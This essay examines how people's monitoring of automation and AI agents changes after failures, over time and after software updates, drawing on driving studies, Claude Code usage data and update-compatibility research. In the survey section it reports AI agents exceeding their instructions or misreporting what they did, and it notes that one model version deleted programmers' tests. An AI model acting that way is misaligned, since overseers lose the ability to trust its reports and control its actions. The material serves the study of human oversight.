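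Bagheri and Jamieson argue against complacency as an explanation because it should grow with experience of reliable automation, yet the high-reliability group later looked at closer to the optimal rate. But the group's detection rate stayed low. Parasuraman and Manzey's account could explain this, because it holds that people can look at a gauge without noticing that it is wrong. An eye tracker can identify people who look too seldom, but it can't confirm that those who look often enough are paying attention.

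How often operators find failures may also affect how often they check. An operator who follows the optimal strategy looks at the gauges about 140 times in each block, and finds seven failures with the less reliable automation but only two with the more reliable automation. Bagheri and Jamieson cite a 1963 argument by Jerison and Wing that detecting something rewards a person for looking, which would make it harder to keep looking when there is less to find.

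The gauges also gave no indication of when the automation was likely to fail, so participants could not reserve their looks for those times. Many real systems do give such indications. In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) studied automation whose reliability depends on context. The calculation above predicts that operators who know the context will look more often when reliability is low and less often when it is high, perhaps with no increase in total looks.

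The benchmark has weaknesses, some of which Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledge. It assumes that people look at regular intervals, although a sensible operator would check the fuel more often as it neared a limit. It also assumes that they never look away from the screen, even to find a key. Few people took part in the metronome sessions, so it is uncertain how much each checking rate reduces performance. Still, Moray and Inagaki are right that some benchmark is necessary, because without one, operators may be called complacent only because they missed something.

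Operators can also check rarely for different reasons. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, proposed in 2012 that investigators stop using the word "complacency" and ask whether a person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. In the formula, the first person has too low a value for *λ*, while the second has the right *λ* but puts a low value on the damage or a high one on the time a check takes. Experiencing a failure should help the first person, who lacked information, but may do little for the second, who already knew that failures happen.

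Aerossurance gives the example of railway workers near Doncaster who, in May 2015, walked back along a line still open to trains and were nearly hit. They had made the same walk safely earlier that day. The whole team later agreed that complacency had played a part, but that doesn't show whether they had thought no train would come or had known the risk and taken it to save time.

### When better understanding doesn't improve checking

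In an experiment with a writing assistant, people with a better mental model of the system tended to oversee it less well, contrary to expectation. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people to write a cover letter for a customer-service job in 15 to 20 minutes. Participants could press a key to see up to five suggestions for how to continue, and the researchers had arranged for two of every five to contain a spelling or grammatical error.

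Half the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model produces the suggestions and how the program filters them. The second group did better on questions about how the system worked. Rismani and colleagues expected the second group to accept fewer flawed suggestions and write letters with fewer errors.

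Instead, their letters contained moderately more errors per word (0.67 standard deviations), as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly. They also accepted more flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, what share they accepted or how much they edited them. Two researchers rated the letters for relevance, flow and tone, and found no significant difference between the groups.

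Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation made the system seem more competent, so people trusted it more than they should have. Participants who had seen the longer video found the assistant easier to use, but this result was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing several ratings at once. The questionnaire covered usefulness, ease of use, quality, control and ownership, but not trust, so the researchers' interpretation remains a guess. Participants who had seen the longer video may instead have concentrated on what the suggestions said and paid less attention to spelling.

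The result is also uncertain. Sixteen of the 24 people in the first group were native English speakers, compared with ten of the 24 in the second. Rismani and colleagues found no sign that language background explained who accepted flawed suggestions, but they did not report testing whether it explained the errors in the finished letters, which also include people's own mistakes. In their pilot study of eight people, the difference went the other way. Flawed suggestions made up 11% of those accepted by people with the fuller explanation and 22% of those accepted by the others.

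Even if the result holds up, it is weak evidence against teaching operators where automation fails. The longer video explained how the assistant worked, but the researchers had chosen at random which suggestions to spoil, so knowing about language models couldn't have helped participants predict which ones to distrust. Dzindolet's students were in much the same position. Their trust rose when they learned why a detector made errors, though this didn't tell them which of its answers were wrong.

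Participants in both groups noticed that some suggestions contained errors, which could have led them to check more carefully. Two in five suggestions were flawed, and reading every one carefully would have taken little effort because each was only a sentence or so long. Some participants may have decided that a few mistakes mattered less than finishing on time. Rismani and colleagues conclude that designers of writing assistants should put less effort into explaining how the system works and more into features that show the quality of each suggestion and prompt the writer to reconsider.

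## How long closer monitoring lasts

An operator who checks more closely after a failure should usually relax again at some point. Suppose an AI agent makes a bad mistake, and the developer now thinks it equally likely that the agent fails on 5% of tasks or on only 0.5%. Each correct result makes the higher rate a little less likely, and after *n* of them in a row the odds in its favour are

(0.95/0.995)ⁿ to 1

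After ten correct results, there is still a 39% chance that the higher rate is the true one. That chance falls below 10% after 48 correct results. At ten tasks a day, a developer who checks every result has good reason to keep doing so for about a week and then check less often.

Few operators calculate how long they should keep monitoring more closely after a failure. How soon they relax seems to depend on how much time and effort the checking takes and on whether anything keeps reminding them of the failure.

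### The first few minutes

Drivers may relax almost as soon as the car drives properly again. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 people in a simulator whose car held its lane and speed on a motorway. Drivers could watch YouTube videos on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. Each person did three drives of about 15 minutes. In the third, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds, early in the drive for half the drivers and late for the other half. The drivers wore eye-tracking glasses and rated their trust aloud, from 1 to 7, eight times per drive.

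Drivers who experienced the swerves early spent a larger share of their time watching the road after the first swerve, but that share soon fell back. By the end of the drive it did not differ significantly from the beginning. Their trust fell immediately and took longer to recover. Oddly, it was already higher ten seconds after the second swerve than at the previous rating, perhaps because drivers had already seen one swerve pass. It then kept rising over the next two ratings.

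This is weaker evidence of quick relaxation than it looks, because much of the extra looking may have happened during the swerve, when anyone would look up from a video. Ebinger and colleagues measured attention in one-minute periods, so they couldn't easily separate 20 seconds of watching a swerve from a full minute of closer monitoring. The analysis included only 19 people, so a small lasting increase could have gone unnoticed. Still, the drivers probably didn't stay much more watchful for the remaining 11 minutes or so.

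Staying watchful would have been reasonable. The car had swerved twice in the first four or five minutes, and at that rate a driver could have expected about five more swerves.

The same drivers did monitor more closely when they had a continuing reason to. In their second drive, it rained heavily, the car wobbled towards the lane marking four times, and the researchers told them that half their payment depended on how well they drove. They looked at the video 27% of the time, compared with 42% in their sunny, uneventful first drive. The rain, the wobbles and the payment condition were all part of the same drive, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most.

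Early and late swerves lowered trust by similar amounts, 31% and 35% of its previous level. But drivers' reactions varied widely, and each group had only 20 drivers. The data are compatible with late swerves lowering trust by up to 19 percentage points more than early ones, or up to 12 points less.

Ebinger and colleagues also suggest why earlier researchers disagreed about whether early or late failures harm trust more. One group added up trust ratings across a session and found early failures more harmful, but an early failure has more time to lower the total. Asking about trust only at the end makes early failures look less harmful, because people who met one have had time to recover. That may have happened in Sanchez's deer-warning experiment.

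### Over a whole session

Closer checking can last much longer than a few minutes. Reichenbach's students, who saw their diagnostic aid fail at the start, were still checking almost everything two hours later. But they only had to check when a fault occurred, each check took a few clicks, and the experimenters had told them to check every time. The drivers, by contrast, had to keep looking away from a video to watch a car that was usually working properly.

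Trust can also recover slowly when a task is split into separate runs. In a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray, people operated a simulated pasteurisation plant and could control its pumps by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. Trust fell when a pump developed a fault, and took several runs to recover after the fault was gone. Lee and Moray modelled trust on each run as depending partly on trust on the previous run. If 60% of the lost trust carried over each time, for example, a three-point drop would shrink to 1.8 points after one fault-free run, 1.1 after two and 0.6 after three.

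An operator's trust can stay low without changing what they do. Lee and Moray suggested that people choose between automatic and manual control by comparing their trust in the automation with their confidence in themselves. An operator who trusts the controller less after a fault, but still trusts it more than their own manual control, will leave it on.

The best-known evidence that monitoring declines over a session is a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, which Bagheri and Jamieson later repeated with eye tracking. Over four 30-minute sessions, participants caught about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about 82% when its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

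The number of failures can't explain this difference. People whose automation was constantly unreliable faced seven failures every ten minutes, more on average than people whose automation switched between high and low reliability, yet they caught a smaller share of them. Perhaps each switch to low reliability surprised people and renewed their distrust, whereas people got used to a steady rate of failure, even a high one.

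Missed failures also make the problem worse. If automation fails once every five minutes and an operator catches a third of the failures, they see one every 15 minutes. If they take that as the true rate and use the square-root rule for the best checking interval, they will wait about 1.7 times as long as they should between checks.

Participants caught failures very well when their only job was watching the gauges, so boredom alone doesn't explain the decline. The decline seems to have depended on having other tasks to do, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of complacency.

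In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman tested automation that failed only once in a 30-minute session. Only about half of the participants doing several tasks noticed the failure, and people were less likely to notice it in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. Because these participants had seen no earlier failure to make them wary, the results give a rough idea of how quickly ordinary watchfulness fades. A failure would have to counteract that fading to have any lasting effect on monitoring.

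### Over weeks of driving

Cameras in real cars show what happens over longer periods. Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, lent ten people a Volvo with a driver-assistance system called Pilot Assist. At first the drivers were about as likely to handle electronics or take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as without it. After a month with the system, they were more than twice as likely to do so as at the start, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group.)

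Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, reanalysed that group and added two more. They counted a driver as distracted if they were using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming, or doing something else that needed their eyes and hands. Each cell below gives the first fortnight and then the second:

| Group | Hours with Pilot Assist | Distracted with Pilot Assist | Distracted in manual driving |
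|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 1.6, then 1.0 | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 12.1%, then 16.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 2.4, then 0.6 | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 12.8%, then 9.6% |
| C (9 drivers) | 18.0, then 7.9 | 31.8%, then 33.7% | 15.2%, then 18.7% |

Drivers in groups A and B at first paid more attention with Pilot Assist than without it, but no longer did by the second fortnight. These figures come from very little driving, however. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes with Pilot Assist, so it represents roughly nine minutes of distraction among ten people. Group A's increase on this combined measure was not statistically significant, though its increase in taking both hands off the wheel was.

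In the recordings from the first two weeks, group C's drivers used Pilot Assist for an average of two hours each, compared with 10 to 14 minutes in the other groups. If caution fades with use rather than with time, most of the drop in group C's caution could have happened within those two weeks, perhaps within days.

However, the groups differed in other ways. Volvo dealers updated the software between groups, and Reagan and colleagues recruited group C based on how much people drove on motorways. In training, groups A and B heard mainly about what Pilot Assist could and couldn't do, while group C heard more about its benefits. That difference alone might have made group C less careful from the first day.

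Some of the growing distraction is unrelated to automation. Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, followed 30 people who were new to Level 2 systems through six to eight weeks of commuting. On one randomly chosen day each week, the drivers had to leave the automation off. They did more secondary tasks as the weeks passed, and the rise in texting did not differ significantly between driving with and without automation. They texted little in the first week and much more afterwards, which suggests they were getting used to a borrowed car with a camera in it.

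Cooper and colleagues' control days, when drivers had to drive by hand, also kept the automation from looking more distracting than it was. Drivers did more secondary tasks with the automation on than when they chose to drive by hand, but not significantly more than on the control days. They tended to choose manual driving in heavy traffic or bad weather, when they would have done fewer secondary tasks anyway.

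Among drivers who received warnings to hold the wheel or watch the road, the warnings became more frequent over the weeks, a change more specific to the automation. The drivers could have become less attentive or learned that a warning was harmless and easy to dismiss.

Tesla drivers seem to have learned the second lesson. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a month-long study of 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot. If Autopilot didn't detect the driver's hands on the wheel, it displayed a reminder, then escalated to louder alarms, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The drivers received 3,858 warnings in a little over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles.

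Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while that of escalations fell by 64%. Drivers answered reminders sooner, usually by nudging the wheel. But in the ten seconds before and after an alert, they looked away from the road and did other things more often than they had at first. They also took their hands off the wheel sooner after the alert stopped.

The drivers had learned the reminder system's exact limits and did just enough to stay within them. A nudge of the wheel was enough to satisfy a warning, so they learned to nudge the wheel. About half the alerts were also mistaken in a sense, because they came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, which is unlikely to have encouraged drivers to take them seriously.

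The Volvo and Tesla drivers began cautiously because the systems were new to them, and none of these researchers separated drivers whose automation had failed from drivers whose automation hadn't. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) come closest, with recordings of real drives in which the automation switched itself off. Drivers then made shorter glances at the road and looked back and forth between the road and the instruments, apparently to find out what had happened. They were monitoring more closely in a sense, but they sometimes looked away from the road just after they had become responsible for steering again.

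Experienced drivers do not necessarily need time to relax at the start of a trip. *Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners. Immediately after they switched Autopilot on, they looked down and at the centre screen more, and drove with their hands off the wheel more. They appear to have formed these habits on earlier trips. If so, a failure one day would affect their monitoring the next day only if it changed the habits.

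### How developers' supervision changes with experience

Companies that sell AI agents can observe far more people than any driving study can. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Users can also turn on full auto-approval, and they can interrupt the agent at any time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them, and that by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Yet more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

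Anthropic explains this as a change of strategy. New users approve actions one at a time and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, experienced users still monitor the agent but target their checks better, much as the developer who knew about time zones could check less overall and catch failures sooner.

The rise in interruptions is only modest evidence of better-targeted monitoring. A user who rejects a bad command at the approval prompt and one who interrupts the agent after auto-approving it may have noticed the same problem, but only the second is counted as interrupting. When Anthropic sorted interruptions by reason, it found that users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted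 because they had what they needed.

Longer turns could also produce more interruptions without closer monitoring. If an experienced user's turns contain more than 1.8 times as many actions as a new user's, interrupting 9% of turns instead of 5% means interrupting less often per action. A difference that large is quite possible. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that one instruction set off about five actions in sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and about 12 where they seemed to be an expert. Experts at a task aren't always long-standing users, but the two groups probably overlap.

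Experienced users may also give the agent harder work. Anthropic found that people interrupted more on complex tasks, and acknowledges that this could explain part of the rise in interruptions. Harder work could also help explain the auto-approval, because approving hundreds of steps one by one is tedious. The estimated value of the average session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026, so the work does seem to have become more ambitious, though that figure covers all users, not just experienced ones.

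Auto-approval could be more common among long-term users than new ones even if nobody changed their behaviour. Suppose 1,000 people sign up, of whom 200 always use auto-approval and 800 never do. If 160 of the first group and 240 of the second are still there months later, the share of users on auto-approval will have risen from 20% to 40%. This could happen because people who dislike the agent's mistakes have good reason both to check every command and to leave.

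Anthropic's figures don't show how many users left. But they cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the middle of February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users aren't typical of everyone who tried the product. Inexperienced users may also give up more easily. Anthropic found that apparent novices abandoned 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5–7% for everyone else, though abandoning a session isn't the same as leaving for good.

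### Approving almost everything

Habituation could also explain the rise in auto-approval. Users may get so used to harmless requests that they stop reading them, then turn them off because they no longer see the point.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users could have read every prompt and still approved this many, because if one command in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.5% of commands.

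Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

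So the testers were careless from the start and became more so within a single session. Some of the decline could arise because people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach 50 of them. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would. The announcement is also an argument for replacing permission prompts with auto mode, in which a separate automated check reviews each command. Even so, 5% is a very low rate for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

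The same users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. This fits the idea of better-aimed monitoring, since a plan takes a minute to read and a bad one can waste an afternoon, whereas any one command is almost certainly fine. But not every rejection means the user caught a failure, because people may also reject a plan when reading it makes them realise they wanted something else.

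I suspect that developers both habituate and learn to target their checks better, and that the two effects apply to different checks. Developers seem to keep making the checks that regularly turn up something worth changing and stop making the ones that almost never do. As with other learned carelessness, the danger is a rare, serious failure, such as a command that deletes a database, because developers have learned to ignore the kind of prompt that would have let them stop it.

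None of these usage data isolates the effect of experiencing a failure. That would require comparing how a developer's checking changed after a failure with how it changed over the same period for a similar developer whose agent hadn't failed. The testers saw a dangerous command only once, and approving it did no harm, so their results can't show whether people would read the next 50 prompts more carefully after approving a command that caused harm.

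### What people say they do after a failure

Researchers can also ask people what they changed. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) surveyed 73 experienced users of AI agents about "delegation failures", in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't want or expect, such as by exceeding its instructions or reporting something it hadn't done. Each participant read about five kinds of failure, said whether they had experienced each, and described what they would do immediately and in the longer term.

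Changes to the agent's instructions were the most common longer-term change, making up 36% of those described by people who had experienced the failure. People tended to restrict an agent's permissions if it had overstepped its authority, and to check its work by hand if it had misreported what it did. One participant, whose agent had changed more than it should have, threw away all its changes and made the fix by hand. They now spell out the limits of each task and read every change before accepting it, instead of trusting the agent's summary.

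People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing permissions, while those who had experienced it tended to suggest new instructions and more manual checking. Participants also rated a failure they had experienced as less serious and easier to notice than one they merely thought plausible, and were more willing to go on delegating. They may have learned to handle it. But the survey covered experienced users, so it may have missed people who stopped using agents after a very damaging failure.

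The survey also suggests one reason that closer monitoring might not last. Developers won't be looking for a failure in their daily work if they remember it only when someone describes it. Before showing participants any examples, Mittal and colleagues asked them to recall a failure they had experienced, and only 36 of the 73 described a specific one that fitted the definition. Participants recognised many more when they read examples. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about agents being excessively positive had experienced it, yet no participant had mentioned it unprompted.

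Mittal and colleagues did not measure behaviour, so their study can't show how long the people who say they now read every change will keep doing so. Some precautions should last longer than others. Manual checking takes effort every day and on most days finds nothing, which is how the shortcuts that Dhanorkar's participants described become habits. Adding an instruction or tightening a permission takes effort only once, and it stays in place even after the developer forgets the reason for it.

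Settings preserve trust in the same way. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A rule written after a good month stays in effect after a bad one, unless a failure happens to remind the developer to remove it.

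## When an update changes the automation's limits

An update that makes automation more accurate can also make an operator's knowledge of when it fails out of date. Suppose a doctor uses an AI system that predicts whether a patient will soon return to hospital. It is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. Unless someone tells the doctor, they will keep accepting the predictions for elderly patients, which are now the ones that most need checking.

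The example comes from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, who built the Marvin game. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), they proposed a way to measure how badly an update disrupts what operators know. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a shorter version of the same work, gives the formulas and main results.

### The compatibility score

The compatibility score of an update is

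(cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

An update that introduces no new errors scores 1.

Suppose the old version of a system is right on 800 of 1,000 cases. An operator who knows which 200 it gets wrong corrects them all, so the operator and the system together are right every time. The new version is right on 720 of the original 800 cases and 180 of the other 200, for a total of 900. Its compatibility is 720/800, or 0.9.

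If the operator keeps the old checking habits, they will correct the 20 errors left among the 200 cases they check but miss the 80 new errors among the 800 they trust. The team's accuracy falls from 100% to 92%, even though the system's accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%.

The same update would help an operator who knew nothing about the old version's limits. If they checked 200 cases at random, they would catch 40 of the old version's 200 errors, and the team's accuracy would be 84%. With the new version, they would catch 20 of 100 errors, and the team's accuracy would be 92%. The expert now does no better than someone who checks at random, because the new version is wrong on 10% of both the cases the expert checks and the cases the expert trusts.

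More generally, if the old version was right on a share *a* of cases, the operator knew which ones, and the update has compatibility *C*, the share of errors that old habits let through is

*a*(1 − *C*)

This formula doesn't include the new version's overall accuracy, so a developer who announces only that accuracy has risen from 80% to 90% has left out the figure this operator needs. A compatibility of 0.9 is also less impressive than it sounds, because a new version that is right 90% of the time would score 0.9 if its errors were unrelated to the old version's.

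The score counts every case equally. Bansal and colleagues also define local compatibility, which counts only the cases where a particular operator trusts the automation. New errors do little harm if the operator was checking those cases anyway. Neither measure accounts for how easy the new errors are to recognise, even though 80 errors that all occur in fog are much easier to learn than 80 scattered ones.

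### An update halfway through the game

Bansal and colleagues tested whether compatibility matters to people by having workers judge 150 objects with Marvin's help and updating Marvin after the 75th. The update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. In the compatible version, Marvin might go from failing on all blue squares to failing only on small ones. In the incompatible version, it began to fail on objects it had got right before.

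Workers given the incompatible update did worse than workers whose Marvin never improved, while those given the compatible update did better. Performance dropped after the incompatible update, then settled as workers learned the new error boundary.

The game's payoffs made this result likely. A worker who always knew when to accept Marvin's answer would earn an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 objects, that worker would gain 15 cents from the update, less than the 16 cents lost by accepting a single wrong answer. A worker who made five such mistakes while relearning would need 400 more objects to earn the money back. An incompatible update can still be worth having if the improvement is large or the operator will use the new version for a long time.

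### How much real updates break

Ordinary training does little to keep operators' knowledge of a model accurate after an update. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict whether people would reoffend, die in hospital or fail to repay a loan, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Every model improved, but compatibility with the earlier version ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Models trained on only 200 examples are probably unstable, so updates to a mature system may be less disruptive.

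Language models show the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is 1 minus the compatibility score. They tested five updates to models that anyone can download, and these are some of the results:

| Update | Task | Gain in accuracy | Old correct answers lost |
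|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Simpler mathematics | 3.1 points | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Short programs | 2.8 points | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Harder mathematics | 23.6 points | 20.0% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Harder mathematics | 1.8 points | 55.2% |

In the first two rows, accuracy rose by almost the same amount, but the update lost five times the share of previously correct answers on programs as on simpler mathematics. The Mistral figure is extreme partly because the old model had only 449 correct answers to lose. All these models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The earlier paper *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates above 60% in some updates, and more negative flips when performance improved only a little.

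Sheng and Lu found that, on multiple-choice questions, flips were concentrated among answers in which the old model had low confidence. The pattern was weaker in mathematics and weaker still in programming, so operators in those areas have less reason to expect an update to leave the old version's high-confidence answers unchanged.

Updates can also change a system's behavior without changing its abilities. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models kept the tests that programmers had written next to their code. In one Python format, Claude Haiku 3 kept all of the tests, Haiku 3.5 deleted them all, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all. A developer who had learned from Haiku 3 that the tests were safe would have been wrong about Haiku 3.5 but right about Haiku 4.5.

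### Changes without a new version

The automation can also change while its name stays the same. In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks that Claude Code had got worse. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), Anthropic had made three unrelated changes. Each affected different users at different times, so people reported very different symptoms.

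A change on 26 March was supposed to clear the agent's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a bug cleared it on every later turn as well, which made the agent seem forgetful and repetitive. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered quality by 3% in later tests, and it withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A developer could have correctly learned in early April that the agent forgot its own decisions, but that limit lasted only about two weeks.

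Even a company that receives complaints from all its users can be slow to recognise a change, and a single operator has much less evidence. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained that the first reports of an earlier set of faults, in August 2025, were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

Asking the same questions every day makes such changes easier to see. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tested several chatbots this way and found shifts that lasted for days. Claude Opus 5, for example, gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before its successor's release. An operator whose tasks differ from day to day has no fixed set of answers to compare.

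### Whether people notice

Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, tested whether people could tell from a model's results that the model had changed. They asked 252 people to identify faces in American Civil War photographs, using matches suggested by face-recognition software. In each of eight rounds, the software used either an old model or a better new one, chosen at random. After every round except the first, participants said whether the model had changed.

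Participants were right 48.9% of the time when judging whether the model had changed. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where there was one and 62% of the cases where there wasn't, so their reports were useless as a warning. They could see the number of possible matches, which averaged 378 with the old model and 20 with the new one. But most rounds used a new photograph, so they may have thought the photograph caused the difference.

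Mohanty and colleagues concluded that the better model hardly improved the team's results. People identified 63% of the correct matches in its suggestions, compared with 56% for the old model, and were no less likely to accept a wrong match. These percentages understate the benefit because they leave out correct matches that the software never suggested. In a separate test, the new model found 76% of the correct matches and the old one found 54%. Multiplying the two percentages for each model suggests that people and software together found roughly 48% of all matches with the new model and 30% with the old. People can therefore benefit from an update they don't notice, at least when they have had little time to learn the old version's limits.

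### How drivers and other users respond

Carmakers can now change a driver-assistance system overnight by sending new software to the car. Mohanty and colleagues describe a driver whose Tesla swerved towards a highway median after an update in September 2023, and several other drivers reported similar problems. We can't tell from these reports how common such failures were, but they illustrate how an update can endanger a driver who has learned to trust the car on that kind of road.

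Some drivers deliberately relearn the limits. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 Tesla users. Some briefly used each new release to find out what it could do, and some temporarily stopped using the system when a release had bugs. The researchers recruited people through online Tesla communities, and 30% of them were engineers, so ordinary drivers may put less effort into relearning the limits.

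Other users mostly want the old version back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some people had built their work around the model and described its withdrawal as a collapse of their routines. They also called its replacement less reliable for complex professional tasks. It is unclear from such posts whether the replacement was worse at those tasks or the users had not yet learned how to use it.

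Users may not know which version they are supervising. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, includes one user's complaint that the product overrode their choice of model and selected one automatically.

### Comparing the remedies

The 1,000-case example can show how several responses to an update compare. Suppose a release note warns about one kind of work, which accounts for 100 of the 800 trusted cases and 60 of the 80 new errors. Suppose also that the developer could have released a more compatible version, which is right on 792 of the 800 trusted cases and 88 of the other 200. Its overall accuracy is 88%, compared with 90% for the version in the example.

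| Response | Cases checked | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|
| Stop checking because the new version is better | 0 | 100 |
| Keep the old habits | 200 | 80 |
| Keep the old habits and check the work named in the note | 300 | 20 |
| Keep the old habits with the more compatible version | 200 | 8 |
| Check everything for a while | 1,000 | 0 |
| Learn exactly where the new version fails | 100 | 0 |

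**Release notes** help only if they name the behaviour that has changed. Mohanty and colleagues followed ten regular users of a photo-identification site, who knew that a new model was available but not how it differed. The users formed conflicting theories about what each model was good at, and some thought the old one was slower, although both took the same time.

A demonstration can work better. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each update, some participants watched the old and new versions on the grid where they had just corrected the agent, while others watched them on a grid chosen to make the difference between the two versions' scores as large as possible. Participants then chose which version to keep.

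When the update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the most revealing grid chose correctly 72.7% of the time, while those who saw the familiar grid did so 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. Another group received only a notice that the agent had changed, and they couldn't reject the update, so the experiment doesn't show how well a detailed written note would have worked.

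StatePoint's *Understanding Your Car's Evolving Technology* (2024), a promotional article, describes two University of Iowa simulator studies of car software updates, one with driver education and one without. The researchers concluded that drivers don't necessarily need education about updates to features that work without driver input, such as automatic emergency braking.

**Compatible training** puts the work on the developer. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce a penalty *L*, which is larger the less probability the model gives to the correct answer. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty for new errors:

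total penalty = *L* + *λD*

*D* equals *L* if the old version got the case right, and 0 if it didn't. The developer chooses *λ*, which sets how much compatibility matters. If the new model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6, *L* is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. With *λ* = 2, the total penalty is 1.53 if the old version was right and 0.51 if it was wrong, so training gives more weight to cases the old version got right.

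In their tests on the three prediction tasks, compatibility at first rose with little loss of accuracy, but raising it further reduced accuracy more. *MUSCLE* reduced negative flips in language models by training a small added component, and mostly kept the performance gains. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users, which is useful because people rely on a system for different things. These tests used stored data, so the main evidence that compatibility helps people is still the Marvin game.

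Operators can **temporarily return to closer checking** without the developer's help, but researchers don't seem to have tested this as a response to updates. In the example, 10% of the trusted cases are now wrong, so an operator who checks 29 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one new error. At ten tasks a day, eight of them trusted, this takes about four working days. If only 1% were wrong, the same chance would require about 300 checks, or more than seven weeks. Qwen2.5 came out only three months after Qwen2, so an operator could spend much of the time before the next version finding out where the current one fails.

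Operators will probably learn the new limits more slowly if they have to wait for failures, since people in the vessel experiments took a long time to adjust to unannounced drops in reliability.

**Re-testing** uses cases whose correct answers the operator already knows. Operators need to include both past failures and a sample of ordinary work that the old version handled well. They remember past failures and may have kept them, but those cases can show only what the update has fixed. In the example, the new version gets 180 of the 200 old failures right, but all 80 new errors are among the old successes. An operator who re-tests only past failures would miss these errors and may relax when they should be more careful.

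Software developers call this regression testing. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, recommend it for language models after finding that updates could make a toxic-comment detector perform worse. They warn that the usual methods need changing, partly because the same model can answer the same question differently. Operators should therefore run each test several times on both versions. *RETAIN* (2024) presents a tool for comparing two models' outputs in such testing.

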